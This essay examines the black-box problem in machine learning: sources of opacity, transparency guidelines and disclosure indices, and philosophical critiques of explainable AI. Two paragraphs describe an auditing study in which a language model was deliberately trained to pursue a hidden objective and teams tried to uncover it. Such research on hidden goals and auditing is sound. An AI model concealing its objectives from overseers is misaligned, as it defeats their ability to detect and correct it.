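# The Black-Box Problem in Machine Learning and the Ethics of Explanation

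## What makes a learned model a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose workings are hidden from them or beyond their understanding. In machine learning, a computer fits a mathematical model to examples, and many of the resulting models are black boxes even to the people who built them. Doctors use such models to predict disease, and lenders use them to judge applicants. The answers are often right, but nobody can explain in understandable terms how the models produced them. The term "black-box problem" usually refers to the practical and moral difficulties that follow. The ethics of explanation is the study of who owes whom an explanation of such answers, and what kind of explanation is adequate.

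Specialists have the problem too. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, detect some 600 million collisions a second and keep about 100 of them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel reports that when colleagues considered using machine learning to choose which collisions to keep, some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because they would no longer be able to reconstruct why the system had kept one collision and discarded another.

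The phrase "black box" is older than machine learning. During the Second World War, engineers at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed radar components in black-speckled cases, and the phrase came to mean describing a part by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby imagined an experimenter with a sealed device of unknown origin, who flips its switches, records each response, and in time can predict the next one without seeing the mechanism. Claude Shannon showed that indefinitely many different electrical networks can produce the same outward behaviour, so a record of inputs and outputs cannot determine what is inside. Engineers often choose not to look inside, as when a software tester checks a program without reading the available source code.

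The law professor Frank Pasquale gave the phrase "black box" a political meaning in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about institutions in finance, internet search and the trade in personal reputations that deliberately keep their workings secret. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, credit Pasquale with making the term popular, but they trace the worry back at least to 1974, when John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called opacity a "disease" of AI systems.

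### A scorecard and its replacement

Suppose someone with a low income, high debt and a recent change of address applies for a loan. The lender uses a scorecard that starts every applicant at 700 points and deducts 60 for low income, 50 for high debt and 20 for a recent move. Approval requires 620 points. This applicant scores 700 − 60 − 50 − 20 = 570, so the lender refuses the loan.

Anyone with the scorecard can see why the application was refused and how the deductions affected the decision. Without the deduction for income, the score would be 630, which is enough. Without the deduction for debt, it would be exactly 620, which is also enough. Without the deduction for the move, it would be 590, which is still too low, so the move alone did not cause the refusal. The scorecard is an interpretable model because its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it computes its output.

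If the lender's staff wrote the scorecard by hand, someone also chose the number 60 and could be asked about it. Computer scientists long thought software was normally like this. Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who denied in 1976 that programs are black boxes, since people designed them and "we can open them up and look inside".

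A learned model comes about differently. Suppose the lender has records of 200,000 past loans, with the facts on each application and a note of whether the borrower repaid. Engineers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, and give these arbitrary starting values. A training program runs the formula on a batch of past borrowers, measures how far the predictions fall from what actually happened (this measure is the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. In symbols, each step is

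θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ is the whole list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L(θ) the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η a small number that sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps the engineers stop and freeze the parameters, and the frozen formula judges new applicants. As Creel points out, a machine-learning system therefore contains at least two algorithms: the one that does the learning, which people wrote, and the one that comes out of it, which nobody wrote.

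Learning alone does not make a black box. The lender could let training choose the three deductions on the scorecard, and the result would be as easy to read as before. The difficulty begins with the form of the model. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for low income, high debt and recent move, each equal to 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and compute:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₃ − 1)

score = 700 − 110h₁ − 20h₂

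This is a tiny neural network, a model that passes its inputs through intermediate quantities (here h₁ and h₂) on the way to the output. The quantity h₁ equals 1 only when the applicant has both low income and high debt, and h₂ equals 1 only when the applicant has both low income and a recent move. The applicant scores 570 again, but there is no longer a single answer to how many of the 130 lost points are due to income. Removing the low income alone raises the score by 130 points, removing the high debt alone raises it by 110, and removing the recent move alone raises it by 20. These gains add up to 260, twice what the applicant lost, because each deduction now depends on two facts and is counted once for each.

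That network has eleven parameters, counting the zeros, and a patient reader can still understand it. The lender could instead use five thousand small decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the application that ends in a small number, and the score is the sum of those numbers. Or the lender could use a network with millions of parameters that takes in several hundred facts about each applicant. If the lender printed out the whole calculation for the trees, the applicant would read that tree 1 added 0.4, tree 2 subtracted 0.1, and so on to a total below the cut-off. The printout would be accurate and would show that the computer had done the arithmetic correctly, but it wouldn't explain why the lender refused the application. The program code would be even less useful, because whatever the model learned about borrowers is in the parameters. The few hundred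 lines that run a neural network can stay much the same whether the network judges loans or identifies fossil pollen. Creel makes the same point about networks that classify images. An observer with all the weights could trace each artificial neuron's response and predict the verdict, but would still not know why the network got the image right or how much any neuron had contributed.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

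A system is a black box for someone when it is opaque to them. The most widely used account of the sources of opacity is Jenna Burrell's, from 2016. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises these sources as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system.

Any of them can keep the applicant from getting an answer, and they call for different remedies. If the lender keeps its scorecard secret, even three subtractions are a black box to the applicant, and the remedy is disclosure. If the lender publishes its model as program code and the applicant can't read code, the applicant needs training or a statistician's help. But even a statistician can't follow the five thousand trees. Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that "illiteracy"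 is the wrong word for this problem, because people fully competent to understand a machine may fail in practice when it has too many nodes, weights and connections for anyone to examine. They add that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a review can be out of date before the reviewers finish it.

Of the kinds of opacity Burrell lists, disclosure directly addresses only secrecy. It produces transparency, which in policy mostly means the availability of information about a system, its use and its makers. That information may explain nothing. Longo and Kudina point out that published source code may mean nothing to the public. They also give the opposite case, in which ride-hailing drivers have worked out tactics for exploiting surge pricing without ever seeing Uber's algorithm. The drivers' method resembles Ashby's, and it suits people who can try different inputs every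 day, but it is of little use to someone who applies for one loan in five years.

Secrecy also conceals whether the other sources of opacity are present. COMPAS is a commercial program that courts in the United States have used to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, class it as a black box because it is proprietary. Outsiders have no access to the model, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, classes it as opaque both because the company will not disclose the algorithm and because it uses machine learning. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a scorecard whose point deductions are learned from data is also machine learning, but a defendant has no way to find out whether the model is too complex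 to follow.

### Opaque to whom?

Burrell's list implies that one system can be a black box for one person and not for another. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had built this into a definition some years earlier, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on what one can know from it. The scorecard in the drawer is opaque to the applicant on Monday but not to the loan officer. If the officer gives the applicant a copy on Tuesday, it is opaque to neither. Neither of them knows which processor did the subtraction, but that is not epistemically relevant unless the processor malfunctioned.

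Much writing on AI ignores this relativity and treats opacity as a fixed feature of the machine. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that authors sometimes use the word for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people trying to know something, and that it is not always clear they are discussing the same problem. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and grades it by who lacks the knowledge. In Müller's terms, opacity is shallow when a bank tells a customer that the system has declined a credit card and the bank could find out why. It is of the standard black-box kind when the bank's own analysts don't know either, and deep when no analyst could possibly remove it.

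It is hard to say whether many systems reach that last grade. Wood and Rebera similarly distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle, which no human is in a position to understand, and they count virtually every model trained on large datasets as both. But one of their reasons is that the mathematics behind a system may not be known yet, which is a weaker claim than that it can never be known. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks hope that some of this ignorance is temporary.

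Humphreys's earlier account, from 2004, attributed opacity partly to speed, because simulations run too fast for people to follow. Creel argues convincingly that this is a mistake. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards from the logs. Humphreys suggested that slowing a computation down until a human could inspect each step would make it transparent. Creel replies that inspecting a long enough program would take more than a lifetime. Even someone who finished would know every step without understanding how the steps act together or how much each one shaped the result.

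The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a stricter test that deals with the lifetime problem. A person must be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The scorecard passes because this takes seconds. A clerk who needs ten seconds for each tree would get through five thousand trees in about fourteen hours, which might or might not count as reasonable, and would end up with a column of figures and a total. Creel objects that following one route from input to output is a poor guide to the whole model. Suppose the lender's system rejects any form without a date of birth and prints an error message. Everybody understands that rejection, but they learn nothing from it about how the system treats a complete form.

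### The rule, the code and the run

Creel proposes asking what exactly a person knows about a system. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training to focus on the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access. "Transparency" here means knowledge that someone can actually have, which is a stricter standard than making information available. This knowledge has three forms, and a person can have any of them without the others.

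Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. For the scorecard, the rule is "start at 700, make these deductions, compare with 620". The lender's engineers have only partial functional transparency for the five thousand trees or the large network, because they thoroughly know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm it produced. Programs written by people can also lack functional transparency. Climate models are built up piece by piece over many years, and programmers keep them running with kludges, local patches that work but have no basis in theory, until nobody can quite say what rule the whole model follows.

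Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. The lender's staff may know the scorecard by heart without knowing that a programmer made the software count blank address fields as recent moves. Such errors can go unnoticed for years in well-regarded programs. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results. They found previously unknown coding errors in the numerical integration.

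Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data and a particular machine. If a credit bureau sends the lender somebody else's debts, the refusal is wrong even though the rule and the code are correct. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and scores for the risk of reoffending that rely on a person's prior arrests. Where the police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct, the arrest data skew the scores, and inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal this. Run transparency may be the most useful of Creel's forms for an applicant, but it is also the one that publishing the model does least to provide.

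### How a network learns and what it has learned

People often know the learning algorithm without knowing the algorithm it produces. In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge named two kinds of opacity involved. As Doboszewski and Elder describe them, h-opacity concerns how a deep neural network learns, and w-opacity concerns what it learns.

The lender's engineers might not understand how training arrived at these parameters rather than others that would have predicted repayment equally well. This is h-opacity, and the applicant has little reason to care about it. But suppose the network gives great weight to a recent move combined with a new credit card and a change in working hours. The combination could be a sign of divorce, or of something no lender has ever named. What the network has found in the records is then w-opaque, and it may remain so even for engineers who completely understand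 the training procedure. Boge's own example comes from particle physics. In a test on simulated collisions, a deep network given only basic detector measurements beat other methods that were also given the more informative quantities physicists calculate from those measurements. The researchers concluded that the network had found the information in those quantities by itself. Physicists already knew what there was to find in that case, but with a new phenomenon they would have a successful prediction and no concept for what the network had found.

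Anders Søgaard draws a related distinction between inference-opacity and training-opacity. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise it, inference-opacity concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity concerns why its parameters have the values they do. Søgaard tests supposed causes of opacity by adding them, one at a time, to a model that everyone accepts as readable. If a small decision tree is expanded to a million branches, no reader can say why it classifies a case as it does, so size is enough to cause inference-opacity. But each number in the giant tree is still a plain statistic of the training data that anyone could recompute, so size is not enough to cause training-opacity. The result is a reason not to treat neural networks as opaque and trees as clear, since a model made of five thousand trees is also a black box.

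### Transparency, interpretable models and explanations

An explanation answers a particular person's question about why or how a system produced a result, which is different from providing an open file or a simple model. Sullivan argues that models are not explanations on their own, and that they explain only when they help to answer a question. In Sullivan's view, full transparency is not the aim, because good explanations leave things out and true but irrelevant detail does not improve understanding.

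The applicant's case shows that interpretability, transparency and explanation can occur separately. A lender that uses the scorecard but keeps it secret has an interpretable model and gives no explanation. If it publishes a model's ten million parameters instead, it is highly transparent, but nobody can interpret the model and the applicant still has no explanation. A lender could also keep everything confidential and write, "With £4,000 less debt you would have got the loan." This explains the decision with almost no transparency. If the model is large, somebody must have worked out the explanation afterwards by a separate method, and should be able to show that it is true of the model.

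Müller argues that a person who asks "why?" after a refusal wants a justification in terms of reasons as well as the causes. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, as Müller recounts, revised Humphreys's definition to fit this, so that a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. By that standard even the scorecard is incomplete. It shows how the score of 570 came about, but it doesn't justify giving low income 60 points or holding a recent move against anyone. Longo and Kudina complain that the black-box metaphor encourages people to look for everything of political importance inside the machine and to detach the machine from the institution around it. The refusal partly supports their complaint, because someone at the lender chose the cut-off of 620, which was never part of the model. With a cut-off of 560, the same model with the same parameters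 would have led to a loan.

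## Why does almost everyone want AI to be more transparent?

Since about 2016, companies, governments, universities and charities have published hundreds of documents on how people should build and use AI, and transparency is one of the values they mention most. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 of these documents and grouped the values in them under eleven headings. No value appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

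Two later reviews of larger collections found much the same. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe, found transparency in 101 of 116 documents and again found no principle common to them all. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covered 200 documents from 37 countries. The team divided the reading, and one person then checked every classification. Transparency appeared in 82.5% of the documents, and reliability and safety in 78%.

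### How much the counts show

These reviews are not independent. Ienca and Vayena took part in the first two and used the first as a source for the second. Corrêa and colleagues started from two public lists, one of them kept by AlgorithmWatch. In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) compared the collections and traced 74 of the documents in the 2019 review to the AlgorithmWatch list. The collections also contain little from Africa. In the 2019 review, no African or South American country had issued a document of its own, and Corrêa and colleagues found only one from Africa.

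Transparency is common in every review, but whether it ranks first depends on which documents the reviewers chose and how they grouped the words. Corrêa and colleagues cite one review where transparency appeared in 94% of 36 documents but ranked behind fairness, privacy and accountability, and another where it appeared in only 68% of 21 documents.

Jobin and colleagues grouped eight terms under transparency, including "interpretability", "explainability", "communication" and "disclosure", so a document that asks companies to disclose their investments in AI counts the same as one that asks them to explain individual decisions. In part of the 2020 review, a program searched the texts for such words and marked a theme as present after a single match.

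Even documents that call for explanations differ on how much developers should explain. Corrêa and colleagues compare two of them. One says developers should explain AI decisions "when appropriate". The other says they should "expose the reasoning behind each decision" and tailor the explanation to each audience, from regulators to consumers. A lender that explained only its largest refusals could comply with the first document but not the second.

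Few of the documents discuss how to produce the explanations. Gornet and colleagues searched 436 of them for "XAI", short for explainable AI, and for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of feature attribution, which divide a model's output among its inputs. About 4% contained at least one of these terms, while 48% contained words related to fairness or bias. The search would have missed plainly worded requests for explanations, so the 4% is a better measure of how technical the documents are than of how many of their writers want explanations.

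The public also values explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans considered twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that decided by themselves and systems that only advised a person. Samples that matched the American and British populations in age, race and gender then answered similar questions. Their average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68, where 3 meant "moderately important". In a further experiment, ratings were higher when more was at stake and when the system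 was sharing out something scarce, such as vaccines.

### What companies disclose

Endorsing transparency in a guideline is easy. Corrêa and colleagues found that 98% of the documents they reviewed were guidelines without legal force and that only 2% offered practical tools for carrying out the principles. The amount of information that endorsers publish is a better test of their commitment to transparency.

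The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. A company can earn up to 100 points, one for each kind of information it discloses, such as the sources of its training data or the energy it used. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use the models, and how the models affect the economy.

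Jobin and colleagues' 2019 count included documents from IBM, Google and OpenAI. Six years later, IBM had the highest score in the Index's history, while Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues think the large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may be more willing than consumers to ask what they are getting.

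The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and part of the latest drop comes from changes in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, states that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy. The team also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last with 14 points. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers collected the information themselves for six of the thirteen. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

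The Index only counts disclosures. Even a company that scored 100 might be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer.

Some of the information that companies disclose never reaches the public. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies helped to found, studied how 13 developers document the effects of their models after release. It reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes progress as uneven and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosure to private channels. A company can therefore disclose more to a regulator without telling its customers anything new.

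### Different reasons for the same demand

Jobin and colleagues suggest one reason transparency is so popular. They cite an argument that transparency is a "proethical condition", something that helps or hinders people in acting on ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle itself. If so, people with different goals can agree on transparency because each of them needs information to pursue their own.

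Developers want transparency so that they can find faults. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the standard example. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about each patient, scored 0.77. Another model consisted of rules that a person could read, and according to one of them, asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

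The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule was absurd as medical advice. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

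The neural network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed, and they judged it too risky to use on patients. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model in which each fact about the patient, and some pairs of facts, made a separate contribution that doctors could see on a graph. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, but doctors could see these effects and remove them.

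Ordinary testing would not have exposed the fault. Developers test a model on records held back from training, and the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care and survived. A model that rated them low-risk would have scored well. Someone could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" on a patient's form and watched the neural network's predicted risk fall, but only if they had already thought to check asthma.

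Safety researchers worry about similar faults in systems far too large to show on a few graphs. A language model might pass all its developers' tests and still have learned an aim that nobody intended. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much this access helps, but the result supports the view that it can reveal things that questioning a model does not.

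Regulators want to check whether companies are obeying the rules. Ienca and Vayena report that regulators' documents tend to favour audits, in which an outsider inspects the system and its records, while companies tend to favour technical methods of explanation. They add that governments and charities more often ask for openness about people's conduct, such as conflicts of interest between developers and those who oversee them. An auditor checking whether a lender refuses one ethnic group more often than another, among applicants with similar finances, needs thousands of past decisions and would learn little from an explanation of one refusal.

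A decision subject, the person a decision is about, may care only about the explanation for that decision. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, describes a Dutch man named Jason who had waited a long time for social housing and never been invited to view a property. He used his legal right to see his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and screened him out at the first stage. Until then he couldn't contest the error because he didn't know about it.

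The case appeared as a scenario in a survey of 1,480 residents of the Netherlands, conducted for the Dutch data protection authority in April 2025 and published a year later. Only 36% thought it likely that an algorithm was behind such a failure to get a viewing. In the same survey, 19% said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it. Of these, 44% had complained to the organisation and 39% had complained to nobody. Only 15% of invited panel members completed the questionnaire, and some of the unexplained decisions may not have involved AI. The survey shows that people often face decisions they can't get explained, but it did not measure how much they would give up for an explanation.

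Firms that sell or use AI also want transparency because people may refuse to adopt a system they don't trust. One of the guidelines in the 2019 review calls trust indispensable if AI is to fulfil its "world changing potential". Jobin and colleagues found the wish to build trust especially in private-sector documents. They also found a few documents that argued trust can reduce scrutiny and let AI makers escape some of their obligations. The wish to build trust can conflict with other reasons for transparency, because an explanation that reveals a fault gives customers grounds for distrust. A firm that explains its system to win trust therefore has a motive to leave the fault out.

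### When transparency has a price

All this agreement supports the modest claim that less transparency is worse, other things being equal. Suppose two lenders charge the same interest, make the same number of mistakes and protect their customers' data equally well, but only one can explain its refusals. Hardly anyone would prefer the other.

Saying that transparency should take priority over other goals is a much stronger claim than saying it is desirable. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants. A simple scorecard misclassifies 900 of them, while a model made of 5,000 decision trees misclassifies 800. If the lender keeps the scorecard, it can show every applicant how it reached the decision, but it makes 100 more mistakes, some of which are refusals of people who would have repaid. The guidelines don't settle whether the explanations are worth the extra mistakes, because they can list transparency,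 privacy, safety and fairness as principles without choosing between them. Jobin and colleagues note that it remains unclear which principles should have priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

Nussberger and colleagues made people choose between accuracy and explainability. They gave 112 Americans a slider with a completely accurate but inexplicable system at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate system at the other. On average, people set it closer to accuracy, as did 1,344 people in another study who matched the American population in age, race and gender. In both studies, the preference for accuracy was stronger when more was at stake and when resources were scarce, the same conditions in which other participants had rated explanations as most important.

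The study's title, which claims that people "prioritize accuracy", makes the result sound more decisive than it was. The average setting was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so the answers were spread widely on both sides of it. The researchers call the effects of stakes and scarcity in the larger study extremely small. They also concede that they defined accuracy for participants as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. Few people would want a system that was "not at all accurate", however well someone could explain it, but most real choices involve small differences in accuracy, like the lender's 900 mistakes versus 800.

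*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors voted on three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They considered four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send for rehabilitation. They favoured accuracy in the two medical settings, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other two.

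The jurors' reasons suggest a better account of this pattern than high stakes alone, since a criminal charge can change a life as much as an operation can. They favoured accuracy because the decisions affected patients and society, and because accurate systems could make services more efficient. They favoured explanations where people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and where humans could find and correct bias. For example, a rejected job applicant can act on an explanation before applying again, while a patient having a stroke mostly needs the right diagnosis. Thirty-six people can't speak for the British public, but their votes are some evidence that an explanation's value depends on what its recipient can do with it.

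Both studies also simplified the choice in a way that favours accuracy, because participants were told how accurate each system was and could take the figure as given. In the pneumonia project, the neural network's measured accuracy was correct for the hospital records but would have been a poor guide to what happened once doctors acted on its predictions. People often want to look inside a model because they doubt that its measured accuracy will hold up in use. The hypothetical lender can't be certain of its extra hundred mistakes either, because future applicants may not resemble the test data, and some applicants who see the scorecard will notice errors in their records and have them corrected. It is therefore hard to know in advance how much accuracy a transparent model will lose, and the loss may sometimes be nothing; the additive model of Caruana and colleagues lost almost none.

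### From agreement to dispute

Even someone who accepts the drawbacks of transparency has to say which explanation they want. The applicant in the scorecard example would have got the loan if there had been no deduction for debt, if there had been no deduction for income, or if the cut-off had been lower. The lender could truthfully offer any of these as its explanation, but each would give the applicant different things to think about and do.

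No explanation can include everything that contributed to a result. Even a complete three-line scorecard doesn't show where the lender got its figure for the applicant's debt or justify the deductions. Explanations of larger models leave out more, and which facts matter depends on the reader. A developer looking for faults needs to know about strange patterns across many applicants, while an applicant may need one fact about their own file. Whoever writes the explanation has to choose facts for a reader and a purpose, even if they do it without thinking.

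The choice of explanation can favour one side without anyone lying. A lender that wants to avoid complaints has reason to mention only the applicant's debts, because people tend to regard their debts as their own responsibility. A letter that also named the credit bureau and the amount it had reported would help the applicant more, because they might then notice that the debts belonged to somebody else. Both letters could accurately describe how the model reached its score, but only the fuller one gives the applicant a way to show that the lender was wrong.

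Blaming a machine can also protect the people in charge of it. Nussberger and colleagues recall a Covid-19 vaccine distribution plan that put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Even if the formula had been complicated, blaming an algorithm would have helped the officials by drawing attention away from those who had chosen the rule.

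The way an organisation delivers an explanation can have the same effect as its choice of facts. If the lender sends its sentence about debt with a form for disputing the figure, the applicant can use the explanation. If the same sentence arrives after the deadline for appeals, or on the ninth page of a notice in legal language, it is hardly more useful than no explanation. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that publishing information is not the same as communicating it.

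Accepting that less transparency is worse doesn't settle whom an explanation should serve, what it should enable them to do, or how they should receive it. These are ethical choices because they affect who can find a mistake, who has to answer for it, and who bears the loss. A lender can't avoid them by disclosing everything. If it sends the applicant all five thousand decision trees in its model, the applicant has to find the reason for the decision, despite being the person least equipped to do so.

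## Do the critics of explanation reject transparency?

Around 2020, several philosophers attacked the demand for explainable AI. None of them argues that it is good to keep people ignorant, though their conclusions can sound like a defence of black boxes. Most share the guidelines' aims, such as accurate diagnoses and fair loans, but deny that explaining the model is the best way to achieve them. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, is stricter than most supporters of explanation and would keep machine learning out of lending altogether.

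### Pursuing the real aims directly

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. People call a model interpretable if its users can understand it, which replaces one unclear word with another. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists some things a user might need to understand: the prediction, the workings that produced it, or the justification for it. A user can understand one of these without understanding the others. If you ask a colleague why they gave an answer, you don't want to hear which of their neurons fired, and tracing the path through an artificial network may be no more helpful. Krishnan concludes that without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can tell whether a technical feature provides it.

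This is a fair complaint against a guideline that asks for "interpretable AI" without being more specific. But narrower questions can have definite answers. Lipton's test, whether a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, is precise enough to distinguish the three-line scorecard from a network with millions of parameters. The question "Would the lender have approved this application without the debt?" has a yes-or-no answer for any model that someone can run.

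Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified confidence in a model's outputs or protection against discrimination. Other methods can achieve those ends, so people who treat interpretability as the goal have mistaken one possible solution for the problem. For example, an auditor who suspects a lender of discriminating against women can compare past decisions, examine the training records, or submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. None of these methods requires the auditor to follow the model's calculations.

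Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies to several of the critics but largely accepts this point about discrimination. Robbins gives an example that supports it. A program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless outperformed dermatologists but did poorly on dark skin. Skin colour wasn't one of the reasons for its verdicts, so a list of those reasons might have looked acceptable. Testing the program separately on patients with different skin colours would expose the fault.

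The direct approach works less well for single cases. A model that is right 95% of the time may be wrong about a particular applicant. Software can flag an application that is unlike anything in the training records, but, as Buijsman points out, the flag doesn't show whether the model handled it sensibly. The same difficulty arises when a loan officer and a model reach different conclusions from the same income and debts. Krishnan suggests finding out which facts each of them used, since agreement between judges is worth more when they used different evidence. That helps, but it doesn't show which of them misjudged the facts. People usually settle such disagreements by asking each other for reasons. Buijsman concedes that it is partly an empirical question whether people catch more mistakes when they understand why a model gave its answer.

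Safety is also hard to pursue directly, because developers can't test for a danger they haven't thought of. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires an understanding of how a trained system works as a whole. The hidden-aim experiment by Marks and colleagues doesn't clearly favour either their view or Krishnan's. Only the teams with inside access succeeded, which may support Kästner and Crook, but that access included the training data, and reading the training data is one of the direct methods Krishnan recommends.

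Krishnan does not defend opacity. According to Buijsman, Krishnan accepts that scientists may need interpretable models to discover causes and that the public may reject opaque ones. Krishnan also says the paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins argues that the purpose of explanations is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. A person who knows which considerations led to an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. On this view, the explanation should go to the loan officer or the doctor, because a loan applicant who learns that their debts counted against them may not know whether the debts were high enough to justify a refusal.

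Robbins then argues that whether an explanation is owed depends on the decision, not on the person or machine that makes it. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother, but if she suddenly starts to dance, she can say she doesn't know why. Robbins thinks it is as absurd to demand that AI be "explicable" in general as it would be to demand this of children. One example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. A rule that all AI must be explicable would stop operators from using it.

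Few people who write guidelines want an explanation for every decision an AI system makes, and many restrict the demand to decisions that significantly affect someone. Robbins replies that the principle is then not specifically about AI. That may be true, but the objection is to the principle's wording, and a lender would have the same duties under either wording.

Robbins goes too far in saying that the program for emergency calls cannot cause harm. Robbins argues that, at worst, it misses a cardiac arrest that the operator would have missed anyway, but admits in a footnote that operators might come to assume that all is well whenever the program gives no warning. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, adds that people's acceptance of opacity in such uses doesn't make those uses morally neutral. People accept it because a faster response can save lives, which is a moral reason.

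The best-known part of the paper is a dilemma that Robbins names after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*:

1. If a decision needs an explanation, a person must be able to check that the model's reasons are acceptable.
2. A person can check this only if they already know which reasons are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows which reasons are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program.
4. So nobody needs machine learning for a decision that needs an explanation.

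The problem is the claim that people can turn the reasons they accept into a program. Buijsman points out that people can recognise a cat, or tell whether a driver made a decision for good reasons, without being able to write down the rules they use. This is largely why engineers turned to machine learning. The pneumonia project is another counterexample. Doctors who saw that a model treated asthma as protective could tell that this was bad medical advice, but that doesn't mean they could have written a formula for the risk of death.

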